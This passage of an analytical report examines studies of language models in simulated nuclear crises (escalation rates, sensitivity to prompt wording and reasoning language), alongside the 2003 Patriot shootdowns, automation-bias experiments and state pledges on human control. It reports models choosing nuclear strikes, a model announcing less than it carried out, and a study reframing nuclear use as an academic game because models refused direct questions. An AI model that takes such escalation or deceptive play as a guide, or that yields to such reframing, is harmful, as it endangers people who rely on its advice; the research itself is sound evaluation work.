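Gemini made the clearest misjudgement, in a game against GPT-5.2. On the second-to-last turn, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional assault. Gemini noted that its opponent habitually announced more than it carried out, and forecast an all-out conventional effort. On the final turn, GPT-5.2 instead chose multiple tactical nuclear strikes, 625 points above the forecast, and an accident turned them into all-out war. Payne presents this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for restraint. However, his figures show that GPT-5.2 announced the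 same strikes it chose on that turn, so the accident caused the entire difference between what it announced and what happened.

In a different scenario, Gemini made nearly the opposite judgement of the same opponent. GPT-5.2 had issued a "final nuclear warning" three turns in a row while increasing its nuclear strikes. Gemini took the warnings as "rhetorical cover" for a full attack and launched one first. GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose all-out war in any of the 21 games, so Gemini was probably wrong to expect a full attack.

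The briefing had encouraged that reading by telling both sides that the enemy was preparing a massive first strike, the fear behind the KGB's RYAN operation, and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Claude was more sceptical of the same briefing in a game against Gemini. It noted that confidence in the intelligence was only "moderate with significant gaps", and opened by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions. This is the closest the study comes to showing an analyst questioning a report, and it suggests that models can differ a great deal in how literally they take one.

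Some apparent insights into an opponent also came from the briefings. GPT-5.2 described Gemini's leadership as erratic, with "dangerously high risk tolerance". Payne counts this among the characterisations that emerged without prompting, but the game's profile of that leader already used the words "erratic" and "dangerously high". An official reading such an assessment might mistake it for independent confirmation of the profile.

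Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The models were prompted to consider telling their opponents that an escalation had been unintended, but none did. In 1962, by contrast, Washington tried to explain its practice depth charges to the Soviet submarines. The opponents in Payne's game treated the accidents as deliberate. Payne compares this to the human tendency to explain other people's actions by their character rather than their circumstances.

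Assuming that a sudden escalation was deliberate was often reasonable against Claude, because each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15% chance of an accident, while Claude escalated further than it had signaled most of the time at those levels. An accident was a much more plausible explanation for a sudden escalation by GPT-5.2, which exceeded its signals on only 10% of turns. None of the model responses that Payne quotes mentions the possibility of an accident.

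### How much the prompt matters

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight when the game had a deadline. Payne concludes that it abandoned its restraint once defeat was close and final. This surprised opponents that had taken the restraint for weakness. But the deadline games also used more alarming scenarios. One briefing stated that success "requires decisive nuclear action" and another that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the text.

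*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on scenarios that are changed one element at a time. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, a model advises a real nuclear-armed state and chooses between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Eight models answered each of 9,514 scenario versions five times, giving about 380,000 answers. The options appeared in a new random order each time.

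Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers about escalation and a nuclear threat in 8% to 22%. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts overall, and the rate varied by model from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

Full agreement across five runs is a strict standard. A model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time would give it in all five runs only about 44% of the time (0.85⁵). The researchers also used a setting that allows a good deal of randomness. But an official who asked only once would not see this variation.

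To test the effect of framing, Jensen and colleagues added two sentences to each escalation scenario. The first typically reported that analysts saw the other state's actions as "a critical threat to national survival", and the second that some decision-makers were advocating a strategic nuclear strike. The share of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, with no significant change for the other five. When the second sentence mentioned a tactical strike instead, the effect was significant only for DeepSeek.

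These sentences add information as well as emphasis, so some change in the answer may be reasonable. But an automated summary might also use a phrase like "a critical threat to national survival" when the original was milder. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier study by Shrivastava and colleagues in which rewording a military crisis prompt, or running it again, changed the models' decisions.

Changing the country receiving the advice made a bigger difference. Averaged across the models, nuclear options made up 31% of answers when the advice was for North Korea and 10% when it was for the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in nuclear policy. In a small follow-up test, a quarter of the responses for China mentioned its no-first-use pledge. Because the comparison is between countries receiving the advice, it doesn't show whether a model would read the same threat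 differently if another government had sent it.

Language can affect recommendations as well as ratings of urgency. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models, in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, to advise a nuclear-armed state on a single decision in the last turn of a game against a rival that could not retaliate. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of 30 runs in English and in none in Japanese. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended one in 53% of runs in English, 13% in Japanese, and 100% in French and Portuguese. Five models showed no such effect, mostly because they recommended a launch almost every time in every language.

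An LLM had translated the prompts, so the Japanese version may have been subtly milder. Touchent partly ruled this out by keeping the prompt in English and telling Claude which language to reason in. Claude launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese.

A second result from the same test may matter more to people who write instructions for such systems. Without any instruction about reasoning, Claude launched in 40% of the English runs. Telling it to reason in English, even though the prompt was already in English, raised the figure to 93%. The instruction did not mention strategy, and few people checking a prompt for bias would have thought to remove it.

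### Can users reduce escalation?

Elbaum and Panter argue that this sensitivity makes the problem manageable. They reran the neutral version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and tried two changes that need no technical skill. One was to lower the temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words, from 1 to almost 0. This cut the average escalation score by 48%, from 6.37 to 3.33. The other was to add fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, asking the model to write privately about ways to de-escalate before it acted. This cut the score by 57%.

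The original settings produced an average of 0.08 nuclear actions per country per game, or about six across the ten games. There were none with the de-escalation prompt. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict LLMs in national security work are premature because governments will use them anyway and can learn to use them better.

Their results are good evidence that a model's default behaviour can be changed, but weaker evidence that the model had become a better adviser. The study covered one model and one scenario, with ten games for each setting, and it did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. A model asked to think about de-escalation could also score well by treating a real threat as harmless. In Payne's game, GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its opponents, which helped them beat it in the open-ended games.

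Lowering the temperature has a similar limit, because it makes the most likely answer more common whether or not that answer is right. In the benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9% of answers. If 50 words can halve escalation, a careless or frightened user might raise it just as easily. Both sides of this dispute mostly agree that prompts have large effects, but they disagree about whether governments will control them.

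### Whether the games are realistic

GPT-5.2 appears in three of these studies, and its behaviour depended heavily on the task.

| Study | GPT-5.2's situation | What it chose |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Leader facing a nuclear-armed rival over many turns | Never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war |
| Touchent | Adviser told to win, with a defenceless rival and one turn left | Launched in 93–100% of runs |
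| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser to a real state, with five options | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

These figures do not estimate how often GPT-5.2 would recommend a nuclear attack in a real crisis. In Touchent's game, a launch guaranteed victory at no risk, and the prompt did not mention civilians. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use. A model that plays to win such a game is following its instructions, so its answer shows little about what it would advise if the deaths were real.

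None of the three studies compares the models with people, which would help to separate the game's effect from the model's. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US–China wargame, without nuclear options, in which models could respond more aggressively than national security experts. People in wargames also know that nobody will die, so the comparison was fair in that respect.

Scores for a particular model also go out of date within months, because the models change quickly. Payne's paper is dated 17 February 2026, and by 1 March Touchent was testing a later version of Claude Sonnet. The general pattern may last longer. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which 12 models newer than Rivera's, some built to reason at length, also took catastrophic actions in simulations.

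The simulations differ from summarising a cable most in what the model has to do. When it plays a leader, it receives a goal and chooses from a list of actions. When it summarises a cable, it has to preserve what another government meant, including any doubt about that meaning. A model's aggression in the first task may therefore not predict its accuracy in the second. For example, a model that plays a cautious leader could still leave the condition out of a conditional threat.

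### What applies to decision support

Rates of nuclear use do not carry over to summarising and advising, but some of the other findings probably do. The instability applies most directly, because the benchmark already tests models' recommendations, and summaries that varied between runs would cause the same trouble. The effect of framing is also likely to carry over, since real reports contain phrases as loaded as the added sentences. Payne's evidence on credibility is more tentative, because it comes from only 21 games with three models, one of which had an unusual pattern of deception. It suggests that an LLM asked whether a government keeps its word may give an average that hides how the government behaves under pressure, and may overlook the chance that an act was an accident.

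A direct test would measure how summaries affect their readers. Former diplomats could write a few hundred new messages in Russian and Chinese, and record in advance how firm each threat was, what would lead the sender to withdraw it, and whether the act it referred to was deliberate. The messages would need to be new because famous ones, such as Kosygin's in 1967, may be in the models' training data. LLMs and human analysts would then each write short English summaries. Experienced officials would read one version of each message, chosen at random from the LLM's summary, the analyst's summary and a full professional translation. They would estimate how likely the sender was to attack and say what they would do next.

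The researchers would compare those estimates with what the writers had meant, counting missed threats as well as imagined ones. They would run each model several times, varying the instructions and the language in which it reasoned. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious misreadings from 5% to 10%, they would need about 430 independent readings in each group, and more if many officials read the same messages. The officials would still know that no missiles were coming, but so would those reading the human summaries, so the difference between the groups would show what the LLM had added or lost. Jensen and colleagues call for related work on people using these models and on complete systems like those that might support intelligence analysis.

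## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the limits of human approval

The usual safeguard against bad military advice from a machine is to require a person's approval. American Patriot air-defence crews were responsible for that approval during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They shot down two friendly aircraft that looked like missiles on their screens, killing three airmen. Patriot is a conventional weapon, and its computers used programmed criteria, not a language model. But official inquiries recorded in unusual detail what the crews saw and could check.

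### A British Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles as the Tornado began to descend. Their radar screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, heading straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which equipment on a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide and chose to fire.

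The computer had compared the aircraft's flight path and other features with its criteria for a hostile missile. The criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the board of inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The lack of an IFF reply was one of the criteria, so the crew could not use it as independent confirmation.

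The Tornado did not reply because its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The board counted this as a contributing factor, although a power failure might have prevented a reply to that code too. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had no wider picture of the aircraft around them.

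The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have seemed dangerous to a crew that believed a missile was heading for them. The Army had also trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Its investigators found no negligence.

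### An American F/A-18

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier when a Patriot battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's account. The battery notified its command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The command centre ordered the launch of two interceptors, and White was killed.

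Central Command's published summary did not explain why an aircraft had looked like a much faster missile. If both batteries' computers misread the track in the same way, the second report added little evidence. Matching screens at four American command posts had similarly added no evidence in November 1979. The staff also believed they had no time to investigate. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the investigators as writing that the command centre "had to quickly launch a countermissile".

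### Why the crews trusted the computer

The software performed well against real missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that over 30 days Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. In the same period, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

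American Patriot units fired on only 11 targets in the whole campaign, and two of them (18%) were friendly aircraft. The error rate per observation was much lower. The board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, and if the true figure was two million, two shootdowns would mean one fatal error per million observations. That is an excellent record for a classifier, but a crew with a missile symbol on the screen needed to know how often such symbols were wrong, and they could not infer that from a low error rate per aircraft.

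John Hawley, a researcher at the Army Research Laboratory, studied the shootdowns at the request of General Michael Vane, who was worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) reports that operational tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft. Developers had not fully fixed the problem, and operators' training had not covered it. The crews practised routines until they could do them quickly, but had little practice questioning what the screen showed. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Its own inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

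The Army had also trained Patriot officers for 12 years to concentrate on ballistic missiles. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), it admitted that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, who did what the Army had trained them to do.

The British board recommended more research into IFF failures and closer coordination between the people who planned airspace use and those who ran operations. The senior officer who reviewed its work added that every aircraft should complete an IFF check with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit should warn the crew of every type of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board wanted to fix the encrypted IFF system, which was already known from exercises to perform poorly, and to improve the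 links between air-defence systems. It also called for more operator control over Patriot and for training that included surprises.

Giving operators more control carries a risk, because an operator who stops to question each symbol may let a real missile through. The board acknowledged that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system. Both shootdowns also happened with a human in the loop, since people launched the interceptors. Hawley therefore defines effective control as soldiers making the final decision, and excludes "uncritical acquiescence" to what the machine recommends.

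### Experiments on following advice

Hawley attributes the crews' behaviour to automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's output. Psychologists distinguish two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as the Patriot crews did. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

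In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones and practised five times with feedback. They then identified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they received advice after their first answer and could change it. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst, and this source was described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

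After receiving AI advice, people with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. But many participants had good reason to defer to almost any adviser, since on average they got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 2.5. They also could not know that even the "extensively tested" algorithm was wrong about half the time.

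In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were of similar age and had attended university. The last three rows of the table cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
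| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Rounds with AI advice in which people switched to a wrong answer | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice that was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rounds recorded as rejecting correct AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The third row adjusts for practice scores, attitudes to AI and other differences, so the cadets' greater skill at the task does not seem to explain the gap. Training may explain the gap, but the study cannot prove that it does. The cadets were volunteers from one course, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. They responded sensibly to the description of the adviser, changing their answers nearly twice as often when it was described as well tested.

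The figures for rejecting correct advice are probably too high. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer. But their totals, 1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets, are close to the expected number of easier rounds with any AI advice. Each person had five easier rounds, and four of the nine equally likely conditions involved AI, which gives 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 for the public and about 524 for the cadets. If the totals do include every such round, the study recorded people as rejecting good advice when their first answer was right, the algorithm agreed and they kept it. The study would then be weak evidence that people reject correct advice more often than they follow wrong advice.

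Rejecting a computer's correct advice can also kill people. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode that identification with their own. A crew that had simply learned to distrust computers would have been less likely to shoot down the Tornado, but more likely to make the Vincennes crew's mistake.

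In both experiments the algorithm only classified aircraft as friendly or hostile. An LLM would also give reasons in fluent prose, which might make wrong advice more persuasive or might give a careful reader something to check. These experiments cannot show which effect would be stronger. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Users of a very good translation program could therefore be less ready for its rare mistakes.

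### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the city of Minab. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, though this finding concerns the strike's legality rather than AI.

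The evidence on AI is weaker. The Pentagon began an investigation in March but had not released the results by July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The accounts available by late September came from current and former officials speaking anonymously to Bloomberg.

Their account of outdated intelligence is the best supported part, because commercial satellite images back it up. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Walls separated the two by about 2017, and images from 2018 showed a football pitch and children's play markings. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that an American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility. Targeting officials reportedly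 used images about seven years old that did not show the school, which is puzzling because images from 2019 should have shown it.

The officials also said some Central Command staff relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines more than 150 sources of data. The staff expected it to flag old or contradictory intelligence, but it did not. This is an allegation about what the staff believed, and the Pentagon has not published the evidence for it. Zee News reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the target itself. Palantir, which has an interest in the matter, says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it.

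Speed reduced the chance that a person would notice the error. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, Maven helped staff do in minutes much of the checking that once took hours, and nobody from the teams responsible for reducing civilian harm reviewed the site. Palantir later added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. These tools might not have prevented this strike unless they could also read the separate system that held the analyst's note.

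### When approval is a real check

A person's approval is a useful check only if that person is more likely to refuse when the machine is wrong than when it is right. In an invented example, 50 of every 1,000 machine-written summaries contain a serious error. An official who sees only the summaries may well approve them all, in which case 5% of the approved summaries will be wrong. A second official reads the originals, catches 40 of the 50 errors and mistakenly sends back 95 of the 950 sound summaries. Of the 865 she approves, only 10, or about 1%, are wrong. But about 70% of the summaries she sends back are sound, and returning them wastes time in a crisis.

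A reviewer needs access to the original evidence to do what the second official does. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a symbol on a screen, and MIT Technology Review describes such icons as the computers' conclusions. The staff who prepared the Minab strike worked from a database entry. A leader who receives a two-line English summary of a Russian message also lacks the original evidence. If the summary has changed "may attack" to "will attack", the leader cannot find the error by reading it more carefully.

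The reviewer must also be able to understand that evidence. A president who knows no Russian needs someone in the room who does, as Lyndon Johnson had Llewellyn Thompson in 1967. Even knowing the language may not be enough. In the translation tests described earlier, bilingual people overrated faulty translations until they saw rules on what to look for. Patriot crews similarly needed to know that their software could mistake aircraft for missiles. Stanislav Petrov had some knowledge of that kind when he distrusted the satellite alarm in 1983.

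More time helps only if the reviewer can learn something new. A longer wait would probably have saved the Tornado, because its changing flight path would have given the computer new evidence. A mistranslated sentence doesn't change, so waiting helps only if somebody gets the original, asks for a second translation or questions the sender. There is often time to check a message in these ways. Johnson had hours to respond to Kosygin's ultimatum in 1967, whereas a president may have only a few minutes to respond to a missile warning. The hardest case would be a doubtful translation that arrives during a missile warning and seems to explain it.

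Finally, the reviewer must have the authority to refuse. The rules allowed the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado to fire in self-defence, so the crew could presumably have held fire, but their training discouraged it. A president has the formal authority to reject a summary, but the translator or duty officer who first doubts it may not, especially if superiors want an answer at once. That person needs permission to hold the summary back, or to send it up with the disputed words marked, because by the time it reaches the president there may be nobody in the room who knows that anyone doubted it.

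## What states have promised about human control

Several nuclear-armed states have promised that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The promises differ by only a few words, but those words determine whether a promise also covers the warnings, translations and summaries a leader relies on.

### The pledges of 2022 and 2024

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, who ran arms control policy on President Biden's National Security Council, says that no other recognised nuclear power had made this official policy. Chris McGuire, who suggested such a promise while at the White House in 2021, recalls in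 the same piece that Pentagon staff found the idea strange and asked why anyone would let AI make nuclear decisions.

Britain and France promise, in similar words, "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", as reproduced in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The three governments also submitted a joint paper on responsible nuclear practices to the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025).

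China and the United States made a shorter statement on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping met. It affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", but did not include the word "informing". Vaddi describes this text as simpler and less expansive than the American one, and would not call it an agreement because each government put the same sentence in its own account of the meeting.

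"Informing" could cover an officer assessing a satellite warning or an analyst summarising a foreign message. But the three Western governments have not said which actions are "critical", or what the person involved must do. Su and colleagues found no shared definition of human control among states. Some may mean a human in the loop, while others may accept a human "on the loop", who can stop a system that otherwise acts by itself.

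The American promise also covers decisions to end nuclear use. Such a decision would probably depend on a message from the enemy, so a translation error could prolong a war. McGuire, however, expects that once nuclear weapons are in use "all bets are off", and that AI might then make many decisions, perhaps even about further nuclear strikes. His prediction is not a statement of policy, but it is hard to reconcile with a promise that applies "in all cases".

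These promises are political statements, not treaties. A later president could drop the American promise by issuing a new review, although Strategic Command told Congress in 2025 that it would keep a human in the loop.

### The vote at the United Nations

Mexico wanted a broader commitment and, with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, drafted a resolution on AI in NC3 that the General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025. The Assembly demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over their NC3 systems, whether or not they contain AI. It urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice and to state that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution is not legally binding.

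The Assembly vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against the resolution, while China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026). Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the First Committee, which handles disarmament, had approved the draft in November by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions.

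The United States, Britain and France, which had already promised human control, therefore voted against a demand for it. They explained that the text did not reflect AI's possible benefits for NC3. That is fair, since the only benefits in the text concern disarmament, such as verifying that states have given up weapons. But the demand also went further than their own pledges, because it covered whole NC3 systems and included a request that governments explain how they keep control. Mennesson and Harjani suspect that the nuclear-armed states wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their behaviour.

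The same day, the Assembly adopted a more general resolution on military AI by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea were among those voting against. Britain and France neither opposed it nor abstained, which suggests that they objected to the nuclear text in particular. In an October 2026 debate on military AI, the United States also said that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

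### Russia, China, Pakistan and India

Russia argued that it was premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear-armed states had discussed it among themselves. This procedural argument leaves Russia's own policy unclear. Su and colleagues cite Western studies that found broad support among Russian experts for keeping people at the centre of nuclear decisions, a view that seems to match Russian military thinking for the near term. That is weaker evidence than an official pledge. Russia also inherited Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a partly automated Soviet system intended to make retaliation possible if an attack killed the leadership. A detailed promise would have to cover what Perimeter may do without a human order.

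China gave reasons for abstaining that resembled the Western governments' reasons for voting against. China had already accepted human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, so its abstention did not contradict its 2024 statement with the United States.

Pakistan objected that the resolution missed risks from AI outside NC3 and ignored differences in how states run these systems and how much they disclose. The first objection has some force for translation and intelligence, because much of that work takes place outside any system labelled nuclear. Pakistan, the United States, Britain and France had all endorsed the *Blueprint for Action* from a 2024 summit on military AI. The document includes a point on "maintaining human control and involvement" in nuclear decisions.

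Pakistan also has an unusually strong reason to want faster analysis. During the two countries' conflict in May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. He had an interest in stressing the danger, but the distances are short enough that the problem is real. Su and colleagues think this time pressure gives Pakistan an incentive to use more AI in its response. A person could formally keep control but have time only to accept the machine's assessment.

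India's position became clearer in 2026. An October 2025 report by Su and colleagues described only an unofficial discussion there among retired officers and academics. On 19 October 2026, Manish Tewari, a member of parliament speaking for India in the First Committee, said that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" and that AI in nuclear command raised "real questions", according to The Tribune's *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans*. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) presents his statement as support for a human in the loop, but the sentences it quotes from him cover only the final decision. India also offered to make legally binding its pledges not to use nuclear weapons first or against states that have none, but the reported offer did not include human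 control.

### Warning, translation and verification

The table compares the main texts on three questions. An entry of "none" means only that the promise includes no way for other governments to check it.

| Text | Does it cover warning and intelligence? | Does it cover translation and summaries? | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | Yes, where "critical to informing" a decision | Not named, but "informing" could include them | None |
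| Britain and France | Yes, where "critical to informing" a decision | Not named, but "informing" could include them | None |
| United States and China, 2024 | No, only the decision to use weapons | No | None |
| UN General Assembly, 2025 | Yes, where they are part of NC3 | Not named, and excluded if done outside NC3 | Voluntary reports |
| India, 2026 | No, only the decision to use weapons | No | None |

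The Assembly came closest to addressing misinterpretation in the resolution's preamble, which warned that AI could produce "hallucinations and flawed, inaccurate or misleading outputs and understandings" that might lead to accidental nuclear use. A mistranslated threat would fit that description. But the operative paragraphs, which contain the resolution's demands, apply to NC3 systems, and governments disagree about what those include. Su and colleagues explain that the American definition includes situational awareness and planning, while the Chinese term refers mainly to software for command and control. Chinese and American officials could therefore accept the same sentence but apply it to different equipment.

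Under either definition, a chatbot that an intelligence analyst uses for ordinary work is probably outside NC3. The chatbot error that nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship happened in such work. If a report containing a similar error reached a president during a nuclear crisis, that might not break the Assembly's terms. The American promise of 2022 could apply, because the report would help inform the president's decision, but an official could argue that the analyst who forwarded the report was the human in the loop.

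These promises would be very hard to check from outside. Researchers found China's new missile silos in satellite images, but such images cannot show whether an officer read the original message or only a program's summary. Vaddi notes that outsiders would need to understand how each country's military uses AI, which is "a well-kept secret". A government that let foreign inspectors examine its NC3 software would risk showing them how to attack it, and could change the software after they left. The inspectors would also have to find out whether staff ever question the output, which they could not learn from the software alone.

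The Assembly therefore asked governments only to inform "relevant forums" voluntarily about their policies and how they carry them out, "without prejudice to national security". A state could comply by repeating its pledge, but a published procedure would still help. For example, if a government said that a named office must review every machine-written warning summary, its parliament could ask whether the office existed and how many summaries it had rejected.

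### The argument over a first step

Scharre and Depp call China's 2024 statement a valuable first step but stress that much work remains. McGuire points out that China rarely makes commitments on nuclear policy. The statement rules out the most extreme use of AI, a machine that decides by itself to launch, and officials in both countries can cite it if someone later proposes such a machine.

The promise does not currently require states to give up much. The Pentagon's puzzled reaction in 2021 suggests that nobody there was planning to hand over the decision anyway. The promise may become more valuable if faster missiles make automatic retaliation more tempting. Verification matters less for this narrow promise than for most arms control, because leaders have their own reasons to keep the power to start a nuclear war. They have much less reason to limit AI in warning and intelligence, where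 it might give them an advantage.

Critics reply that a promise about who makes the decision does not cover the information the decision is based on. Suppose a program mistranslates "our forces may attack" as "our forces will attack", a duty officer who cannot read the original passes it on, and the president orders a strike to pre-empt the attack. The government has kept the US–China pledge because a human made the decision. It has arguably kept the broader American pledge too, since a human handled the message. Su and colleagues raise the related concern of automation bias. The Patriot crews of 2003 also had the final say, and they approved two fatal errors.

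Some supporters of the pledges do not want them to cover more. McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to be hugely beneficial in early warning and detection. He thinks the rule to defend is that the president alone decides on nuclear use. Vaddi thinks AI might give a president more time and better information. These are reasonable objections to a ban, but the critics mainly worry about what the human can check. A government could use AI throughout its warning system and still guarantee that officers see each sensor's own report.

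The pledges also don't guarantee that decision-makers will have time to think. Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of China's missile force, wrote in 2020 that China could respond within minutes and retaliate before an enemy's warheads landed. If he is right, China could keep its promise of human control and still launch because of a false warning.

The critics are right about the limits of the texts, but this is a reason to add to the pledges rather than abandon them. Broader agreement will be slow. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian research institute ORF, also cites rivalry and uneven commitments as limits on the UN effort. Even Mexico now describes its aim narrowly. Its foreign minister,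 Roberto Velasco, was still promoting the initiative in early November 2026. La Razón's *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI must never make the decision where weapons of mass destruction are involved, but he did not mention the warnings or intelligence behind that decision.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for cooperative agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. As a modest start, China could accept the word "informing", which the United States, Britain and France already use. The United States could propose this in the AI dialogue that it and China announced in September 2026, if both are willing to discuss nuclear systems there. The word would not make the promise verifiable, but it would give each side grounds to ask how the other checks a machine's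 interpretation of a warning or message before a leader acts on it.

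## Proposed checks on automated translation and warning

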